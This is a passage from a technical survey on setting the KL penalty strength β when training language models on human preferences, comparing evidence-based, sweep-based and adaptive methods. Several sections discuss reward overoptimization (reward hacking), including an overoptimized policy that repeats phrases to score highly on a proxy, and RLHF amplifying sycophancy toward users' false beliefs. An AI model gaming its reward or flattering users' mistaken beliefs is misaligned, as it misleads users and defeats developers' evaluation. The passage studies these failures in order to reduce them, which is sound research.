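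Judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed stories at every size, but judges that only gave a verdict led to the higher peak in policy quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, and a follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. The evidence is also computed from predictions on a fixed set of pairs, so it could easily favor the wrong judge.

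### Heavy-tailed errors

For some errors in the proxy reward, the KL penalty fails at every β. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies gain essentially no gold reward.

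For example, suppose that under the reference model, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. A policy copies the reference except that it gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. This raises the expected proxy reward by about 20 for any large t. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats when t is 1,000 and only 0.00015 nats when t is a million. The KL penalty becomes negligible as t grows because the policy rarely gives the extreme answers.

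When U is heavy-tailed, the normalizing constant Z(β) is infinite for every finite β. The supremum of the KL-regularized objective is β log Z(β), so the objective has no maximum, and no finite β makes the problem well posed.

Light-tailed errors are much safer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The unusual answers above have light-tailed errors but still produce a peak. They violate the independence condition because the answers with large errors can never have a high gold reward.

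Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 units of reward despite being 13 nats from the reference. These reward models therefore look light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

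Preference labels contain almost no information about a heavy tail in the reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 10 gives the preferred response a 99.995% chance of being chosen. Increasing the gap to 1,000 improves the label's log-likelihood by less than 0.00005 nats, so the evidence barely distinguishes a reward with extreme values from one without them. A Gaussian prior assumes light tails, and the labels would seldom reveal an error in that assumption. Bounding the reward is a more reliable protection, because a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed.

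### Biases that annotators share

More labels reduce noise, but they make a bias shared by all annotators look more certain. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is an important example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the case of unlimited data, where the reward model matches people's preference probabilities exactly. In this case, answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user if the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Sufficiently weak optimization against such a reward makes the policy agree more often.

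If people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time on 90% of pairs, but only 1% of the time on the other 10%, the average log-odds of preferring it are −0.28. The reward then favors correction on average, even though people lean toward agreement on most pairs.

To see how the evidence responds, suppose a user states a false belief and the reference policy is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. The correction is the better answer, but 60% of annotators prefer the one that agrees. With labels split exactly 60 to 40, direct calculation with the earlier two-answer model gives the following values.

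| Number of labels | Estimated prior width s | Fitted reward gap favoring agreement | Probability of agreeing at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

With β fixed at 0.1, the estimated precision α falls from infinity with 10 labels to about 0.36 with 30, 0.08 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. The evidence thus favors a weaker pull toward the reference as the biased labels accumulate. Copied labels gave the same fits earlier, but here every label can come from a different person, so grouping related labels would change nothing. The fits correctly reflect people's preference for the agreeing answer, but the evidence cannot show that this preference is wrong.

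This kind of bias appears to be common. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers to prompts that contain a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the reference level is

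β log( E_agree[exp(r/β)] / E_correct[exp(r/β)] ),

or zero if this is negative. Each expectation is over the reference policy's answers of that type. In the two-answer example, the penalty equals the fitted gap, so the policy returns to even odds. Among policies that meet the constraint, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected one, so it gives up little of what the other labels taught. But a developer needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them. Preference labels do not contain that information, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

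Answer length can cause similar problems. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit reward correlated more strongly with length in smaller models and under stronger regularization toward the reference model. Strong regularization therefore does not guarantee that the policy ignores superficial features. Adding a length correction to training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimization.

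### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Besides shrinking all rewards by one factor, a Bayesian reward model can have a wider posterior for unfamiliar answers than for familiar ones, so a developer can penalize answers whose rewards are uncertain. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* by applying Laplace-LoRA to a reward model after ordinary training.

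The reward for each answer becomes a Gaussian centered on the usual prediction, with a variance Λ(x, y) computed from the posterior over the adapter weights. They tried two penalized rewards:

r(x, y) − k √Λ(x, y) and r(x, y) − k Λ(x, y).

Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxy had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labeled the proxy's training pairs. For evaluation, they drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, enough for best-of-n sampling up to about 8.4 nats.

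Under the ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties reduced overoptimization considerably, and the variance penalty may have worked slightly better at low KL divergence. Averaging several reward models trained with different random seeds worked much better than using one, and adding the uncertainty penalty to the average improved results further. Yang and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning, their method reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. Without such protection, failures can be extreme. One overoptimized policy answered a question about charitable companies by endlessly repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality", which the proxy scored 7.1 and the gold model scored −0.9.

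The strength k is a hyperparameter that they set by hand, showing results for a range of values. The evidence can contribute to the variance, though. If g is the gradient of an answer's reward with respect to the adapter weights and H is the curvature from the data, the Laplace posterior gives

Λ = gᵀ (H + αI)⁻¹ g.

For an answer that depends only on directions the data say nothing about, this reduces to ‖g‖²/α. Doubling α then halves the variance penalty, exactly as halving k would. An evidence-based α therefore sets how uncertain the model is about unfamiliar answers, but the developer still has to decide how much reward that uncertainty should cost. If α collapses to infinity, the uncertainty vanishes and the penalty disappears with it. (This is a derivation from the definitions.)

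The penalty also cannot correct a bias that annotators share. With 1,000 labels in the sycophancy example, the reward gap is 0.40 and its posterior standard deviation is about 0.06. A penalty based on that uncertainty would have to subtract more than six standard deviations to remove the preference for agreement.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a prior on the preference probability. Their reward model predicts a beta distribution for the probability that one answer beats another, and a KL term pulls this distribution toward a uniform prior. They prove that if the KL term has weight ω, the loss for one labeled pair is lowest at a preference probability of (1 + ω)/(1 + 2ω). The corresponding reward gap, log(1 + 1/ω), is finite even when every label agrees.

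At ω = 1 the largest probability is 0.67, and at ω = 0.1 it is 0.92. The weight therefore sets the scale of the rewards, which the evidence could estimate in earlier sections. Hong and colleagues instead divide a base weight by the number of example comparisons in the prompt, and they chose the base weight by trying 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

### Averaging that favors uncertain rewards

Averaging over an uncertain reward can make overoptimization worse if the average uses the wrong likelihood. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the reading in which exp(r/β) is the likelihood that an answer is optimal. If r has a posterior distribution, Bayesian marginalization replaces exp(r/β) by its average. The effective reward is then

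β log E[ exp(r/β) ],

which for a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² equals μ + σ²/(2β).

An answer whose reward is uncertain thus gets a bonus, which grows as β falls. At β = 0.1, an answer with mean reward 0 and variance 1 ranks above an answer whose reward is known to be 4. The bonus comes from treating exp(r/β) as a likelihood. If the developer instead averages the KL-regularized objective over the posterior, the effective reward is the mean μ, because the objective is linear in the reward.

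Hahami and colleagues recommend the opposite sign to protect against errors. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior with a less favorable distribution, subject to a penalty of β for each nat of change. For a Gaussian, the worst case is μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty that Yang and colleagues used, with k = 1/(2β). Applied to an ensemble, the same rule approaches the average of the members when β is very large and their minimum when β is very small.

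The earlier example with unusual answers shows how much the sign matters. Suppose the developer knows that the error variance is 9 for unusual answers and 0 for ordinary ones. The gold rewards below were calculated directly.

| Effective reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy + variance/(2β) | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Proxy | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Proxy − variance/(2β) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

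The penalty removes the peak because reweighting by exp(U/β) multiplies the probability of the unusual answers by exp(σ²/(2β²)) on average, and the penalty divides it by the same factor. This depends on estimating the variance correctly. If the developer estimates it as 4 when it is actually 9, the peak returns, and the gold reward is 1.02 at β = 0.8 but 0.06 at β = 0.5.

Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior must be well calibrated and that the variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. They add that the adversary's penalty and the KL weight serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting k = 1/(2β) removes one free choice, but a developer would still need to know β.

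### Resetting the reference model

All of these calculations assume that training reaches the optimal policy for a given β. In practice, the training procedure can matter as much as β. For example, some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which is called a reference reset. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first produces a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) and the second produces one proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β). After i rounds, the policy should be the same as one trained once with β/i.

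In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that it was not. They trained summarization models on labels from a gold reward model and counted how often it scored the models' summaries above reference summaries. The table compares reinforcement learning under a fixed KL penalty with the same method using resets.

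| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, none of the fixed values of β tested matched the resets. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the penalty only moved the policy along one curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Resets reached a better curve, which no choice of β could have done. A method that learned β from the evidence would have missed this improvement, since a reset changes neither the labels nor the prior.

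Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly change the reward. During each round, the gradient shrank after the reward had leveled off, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers. They then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. Compared with a tuned KL penalty, this raised the win rates of Qwen 2.5 models trained to follow instructions from 16.9% to 18.5% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 27.6% to 29.2% at 1.5 billion and from 52.8% to 59.2% at 3 billion.

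The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ackermann and colleagues' theory assumes continuous actions, while language models generate discrete tokens, and they warn that a gradient penalty could favor a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. Resets changed DPO's win rates by less than two percentage points in either direction. They suggest that this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

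## Choosing the strength in practice: sweeps, adaptive rules and a test of the evidence

An evidence-based β must be judged against sweeps and rules that adjust β during training. A sweep takes a lot of compute, but it compares settings by the quality of the trained models' answers, which is information the preference labels alone do not contain.

### What a sweep shows

Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 comparisons. At every size they tried all nine combinations of β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04) and learning rate (1, 2 or 4 millionths), plus one to nine other settings. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks judged by another language model and on seven automatically scored tests of skills such as mathematics and common sense. The best and worst settings at 4 billion parameters were 295 Elo points apart, more than the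 176 points they report for DPO's total gain over the starting checkpoint.

Good settings transferred poorly between model sizes and datasets. Of the nine combinations, the one that was best at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. The learning rate explained much of this. On the main dataset, β = 0.01 gave the best overall score at every size, while the best learning rate fell from 8 millionths at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.4 millionths at 14 billion. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the best β was 0.04 at every size except the smallest.

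The best β differed between the datasets, which mildly supports using the evidence to choose it, since the evidence also depends on the dataset. But 0.01 and 0.04 are the ends of the shared range, so the best values may lie outside it. The UltraFeedback runs also had less than a quarter as many training steps, which could have changed the best settings. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of random differences between runs is unknown.

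The best setting also depended on the developer's goal. At 14 billion parameters, β = 0.01 worked best on the chat benchmarks, and β = 0.02 with a learning rate ten times higher worked best on the automatic tests. At 0.6 billion, the best values were 0.01 for the chat benchmarks and 0.04 for the automatic tests. Maximizing the evidence gives the same β for a model and dataset whatever the goal, so that β cannot be the best choice for both goals.

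Developers can also reduce the compute that sweeps need. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, fix the learning rate while searching for β, then fix β while searching for the learning rate. This takes fewer runs than a full grid but can miss a good combination if the two settings interact. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching both together and stopping weak runs early. The rank correlation between the order of settings after about 30% of training and their final order was 0.85 at 4 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. At 4 billion, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end.

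At 4 billion parameters, training all 18 settings for 30% of the way and finishing only the best three would take about 745 GPU-hours, compared with 1,787 for finishing all 18. The earlier estimate for the method of Harvey and colleagues was about 400 GPU-hours, so training this shortened sweep would take less than twice as much compute. The sweep also requires evaluation, which took another 723 GPU-hours at this size, including intermediate checkpoints and two judges.

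### Choosing by held-out preference loss

Mahadik and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive way to choose a setting, and this result bears most directly on the evidence. They measured each model's DPO loss on 1,300 held-out comparisons, then checked how the model with the lowest loss performed on the benchmarks. They report normalized regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst.

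| Benchmarks | Mean regret of the lowest-loss setting | Rank correlation between low loss and high score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chat | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.14 |

If scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, a setting picked at random would have an average regret of 0.5. Choosing the setting by loss did no better, and at 0.6 billion parameters it picked the worst one for chat.

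*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Training curves and validation results on similar data looked alike across settings, but scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, varied sharply. Among the DPO runs, only β = 0.01 did well, and some others scored below the starting model.

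These findings count against the evidence because it also scores predictions of preference labels. It does so as the labels accumulate, not only after training on all of them, but if the final predictions do not show which model gives good answers, there is little reason to expect the earlier ones to.

The scale results from earlier sections suggest why the loss is so uninformative. Because Adam cancels the factor β in the gradient over the usual range, the displacement of the parameters early in training is roughly proportional to the learning rate, and the implicit reward is proportional to the learning rate times β. Three of the nine shared settings have the same product: 4 millionths with β = 0.01, 2 millionths with 0.02, and 1 millionth with 0.04. Their losses should be similar, but their displacements should differ by up to a factor of 4 and their KL divergences by up to a factor of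 about 16. (This is a deduction that assumes small displacements, and Mahadik and colleagues did not test it.)

Still, the findings are not conclusive, because each run's loss uses that run's own β. The same policy can therefore get very different losses. For example, a policy with a margin of 50 nats on a comparison has a loss of 0.47 at β = 0.01 and 0.13 at β = 0.04. Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates separately within each β, where the losses are comparable. The correlation with the overall score then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.67 at 14 billion. However, this ranking tests only the choice of learning rate, not the choice of β.

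They also tried reward accuracy, the share of training comparisons in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. For a fixed policy, it does not depend on β. Within each β, reward accuracy ranked the learning rates almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes, but the correlations at the three larger sizes were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

Choosing settings by held-out loss worked better in an earlier set of runs. A search algorithm chose β and the learning rate to minimize that loss, searching values of β up to 1. The lowest-loss settings had a mean regret of 0.16 on the automatic tests and 0.39 on chat. These runs started from differently trained checkpoints, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. The results suggest that preference loss can be a useful guide for some goals, though a weaker one for chat.

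Finally, Mahadik and colleagues did not compute the evidence. It depends on an explicit prior and would use all 259,000 training labels instead of 1,300 held-out ones. These differences could matter, but none of them adds information about the quality of new answers. The results therefore make it unlikely that the evidence alone would choose β well, though a direct test is still worth running.

### Steering toward a target distance

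Several methods adjust β during training instead of fixing it in advance. The oldest one for language models comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their models sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences when trained with the same β and different random seeds, which made comparisons difficult. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. At each update t, the controller computes a relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction:

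e_t = clip( (KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ).

It then sets

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, β rises by 2%, the largest change allowed, so doubling it takes 35 updates.

The controller assumes the developer already knows a good distance. A distance may be easier to choose than β, because Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the penalty. The controller also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. If every reward doubles, the β that holds the policy at the target distance doubles too, and the formula for π* gives the same policy.

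The controller can react too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward rose and then fell partway through training, because the policy had moved so far from the reference that the penalty dominated the reward. The initial β can also matter. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers used adaptive control but still searched over initial values between 0.2 and 0.4, and they discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20.

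In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β or dropped the KL penalty. The training recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models have no such penalty. When Lambert's team trained agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. He notes that rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. The choice of β therefore matters most for training on preferences.

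### Adjusting β to the data

β-DPO changes β from batch to batch. Wu and colleagues start from their finding, described earlier, that a larger β helps when the two answers in a pair are easy to tell apart. The algorithm starts from a base value β₀, usually 0.1. For each batch, it

1. computes the implicit reward gap β₀h for every comparison,
2. randomly keeps 80% of the comparisons, favoring those with gaps near the running average M₀,
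3. sets β = β₀ [ 1 + a(M − M₀) ], where M is the batch's average gap and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, and
4. moves M₀ slightly toward M.

With β₀ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a batch whose average gap is half a unit above M₀ gets β = 0.125. Because M₀ follows the batches, the positive and negative adjustments largely cancel over time, and β stays close to β₀ on average. β-DPO therefore varies the strength of regularization from batch to batch, but the developer still has to find the overall strength.

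On a dialogue dataset, β-DPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing β without filtering the data raised it to 55.2%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came with the filtering. The rule works only with averaging over batches. When Wu and colleagues gave each comparison its own β on a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate fell from 29% to 17%, while the batch version raised it from 29% to 35%.

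ε-DPO adjusts β for each comparison by a different test. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether the policy would separate the two answers better if training had used a slightly different β. Training at other values would be too expensive, so they estimate the resulting policies from the formula for π*. If f_θ and f_ref are the current and reference models' scores for the next token before normalization, the estimates use the scores

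- (1 + ε) f_θ − ε f_ref for the smaller value β/(1 + ε), and
- (1 − ε) f_θ + ε f_ref for the larger value β/(1 − ε).

If the estimated log-odds of the preferred answer rise steadily as β falls, the comparison gets the smaller β. If they rise steadily as β grows, the comparison gets the larger β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch then becomes the starting value for the next batch.

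For small ε, the test reduces to a simple comparison. Let D_w and D_l be the token-by-token KL divergences from the reference, added up along the preferred and the rejected answer. Differentiating the log-odds shows that the rule lowers β when

h > D_w − D_l

and raises it when h is smaller. This derivation from the definitions is not in the paper. It helps explain an observation that is: the comparisons for which the rule raises β have smaller margins on average. β-DPO does the opposite and raises β when margins are large.

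The derivation also shows that the rule does not tie β to a particular final value. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the rule lowers β for 60% of comparisons and raises it for the rest. After 400 batches, β would be about 47% of its starting value and still falling. The final strength then depends on ε and the length of training.

The method nevertheless performs well. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.4% with ε-DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 40.3% with DPO. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. ε-DPO assumes that the current policy is already optimal for the current β, which is false early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why large values of ε hurt performance at the start.

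β-DPO and ε-DPO move β in opposite directions and both improve on DPO, so their results do not show which comparisons need stronger regularization toward the reference model. Some of the gain may come from giving comparisons unequal influence on training, because β also scales the gradient.

### Replacing β with a quantile

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, remove β from the loss. They build on SimPO, a method without a reference model that uses β times an answer's average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ. Developers usually tune β and γ together. Writing a_w and a_l for the two average log-probabilities, ξ-DPO replaces the reward gap by the ratio

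m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|.

Multiplying both rewards by β leaves m unchanged, and m always lies between −1 and 1. For example, if the averages are −0.6 and −1.0, m is 0.25. Training pushes m up to a target ξ, and comparisons already past the target have almost no further influence. Without this limit on their influence, a Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%.

To set ξ, the developer computes m for every training comparison under the starting model and takes a high quantile. Fan, Wu and colleagues use the 99.9th percentile when a weaker reward model built the dataset. They use the 95th when a strong one did, because a strong model can rank answers of similar quality. This gave targets between 0.28 and 0.90 on their four datasets. Lowering the 99.9th percentile to the 97th, or the 95th to the 90th, reduced the scores by only about one percentage point.

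Computing this quantile takes one pass over the data, much less computation than the evidence requires. But using it assumes that the initial spread of m indicates how far apart the answers should end up. It also doesn't determine how strongly to pull toward a reference model, because the loss contains no such pull. The target limits how far the loss pushes the two answers apart, but the probabilities of other answers can still change.

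The table lists what each rule leaves to the developer, apart from ordinary settings such as the learning rate.

| Rule | Main assumption | Settings still to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Target-KL controller | A known distance gives good answers | Target KL, initial β, speed of adjustment |
| β-DPO | Pairs with large reward gaps need a stronger pull | β₀, a, speed of the running average, share of data kept |
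| ε-DPO | The current policy is optimal for the current β | Initial β, ε |
| ξ-DPO | The initial spread of m indicates the right separation | Type of dataset, quantile |

None of these rules computes a marginal likelihood, and the first three still need a value that sets the overall strength.

### A recommended procedure

The evidence is most useful for fitting the reward, while choosing β requires evaluating the policy's answers. A developer who trains a separate reward model could proceed as follows.

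1. Remove duplicate labels and group those that may share errors, such as labels from related judges. Run the gradient check on the groups to see whether they support any movement away from the prior.
2. Compute the evidence for the reward model's prior at ten or twenty widths and average over them. If the evidence peaks at zero or keeps rising with the width, use a prior on the width that vanishes at both ends.
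3. Train policies at several KL distances from the reference, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats, using the controller or a range of fixed β values.
4. Score the policies with a measure that played no part in training, such as fresh human comparisons or several chat benchmarks. Check other skills for losses.
5. If the best distance is at the end of the range, extend the range. If the evaluation cannot separate two distances, choose the smaller one.

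Choosing the distance this way removes part of the evidence's effect, because shrinking every reward by the same factor changes the β that reaches 10 nats but not the policy found there. However, the prior shrinks poorly determined directions of the reward more than well-determined ones. This uneven shrinkage can change which answers the policy favors at a given distance, so it is the main reason to set the prior's width carefully.

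DPO has no separate reward model, so the second step applies only to the relative prior widths of different layers. The third step can take less compute, because the mixing formula that Lee and colleagues use also approximates policies at larger values of β without more training. After training one policy at β = 0.05, a developer can approximate β = 0.1 by averaging that policy's scores equally with the reference model's, and β = 0.2 by giving the trained policy a quarter of the weight. These approximations can narrow the range, but the final candidates still need training runs, because a policy trained for a limited time may be far from optimal for its β.

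The developer should repeat the evaluation whenever the dataset or model changes. Short runs on the new model are a better starting point than settings copied from another model. Two judges are useful for important choices because they can disagree. The two used by Mahadik and colleagues agreed closely on chat rankings for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.90, but the correlation was −0.27 at 0.6 billion.

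### An experiment to test an evidence-chosen β

A direct test needs a rule for turning the evidence into β, because the labels determine only the ratio β²/α. The simplest rule fixes α with a pilot dataset. The developer runs a full sweep on the pilot, records the best value β_pilot, and estimates the prior width s_pilot from the evidence. Since s = β/√α, keeping α fixed gives, for a new dataset with estimated width s_new,

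β_new = β_pilot × s_new / s_pilot.

If the pilot gives β = 0.05 and s = 1.0, a new dataset with s = 1.5 gets β = 0.075. Using this rule means assuming that the parameters should typically move equally far on every dataset. The design below is a proposed test of that assumption, not a published study.

A large gold reward model would supply the labels and the final scores. The labels should be random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, because always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward would push the estimated s toward infinity. Four sources of prompts, three dataset sizes (2,000, 6,000 and 20,000 comparisons) and two levels of label noise give 24 datasets. The evidence is most likely to work across the two noise levels, because by Kruzhilov's result the coefficient in the DPO loss should fall as annotators become noisier, and s falls by the same proportion.

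The policy would be a model of a few billion parameters with low-rank adapters, trained by DPO with an explicit Gaussian penalty of precision α. Freezing each adapter's random matrix A and training only B, which starts at zero, makes the weight change linear in the trained parameters and centers the prior on the reference model. With 3 million trained parameters, the gradients for 20,000 comparisons take 120 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which is small enough to store and compute the Laplace evidence without a diagonal approximation.

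Four methods would then choose β for each dataset:

- the evidence rule above, followed by one training run,
- a sweep that trains eight values for 30% of the run and finishes the best two, which takes 3.8 full runs,
- the value with the lowest held-out loss among the sweep's two finished runs, and
- β_pilot without any change.

Each method may use at most the compute of five full runs, including evaluation and calculating the evidence. The sweep should use a separate judge to choose β, because gold reward is the final measure. Outside this budget, a dense grid of β values with three random seeds each would show the best and worst gold reward attainable on each dataset, which are needed to calculate regret.

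The criteria should be fixed before any training. The evidence rule succeeds if its mean regret is lower than that of β_pilot and if the 95% confidence interval for its mean regret minus the sweep's has an upper end of at most 0.1. If the difference in regret between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across datasets, 24 datasets give a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to test that margin. The comparison with β_pilot is essential because, if β_pilot is already good on every dataset, the evidence rule could match the sweep without improving on β_pilot.

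Two further checks would test for the failures described earlier. In the first, the developer includes every label three times and groups the copies, which should change the chosen β by less than 10%. The second replaces all comparisons that contain long answers with comparisons between short ones, which makes the implicit reward less reliable on long answers. If the best β then at least doubles while the estimated s changes by less than 10%, the evidence does not reflect an error that requires a stronger pull toward the reference model.
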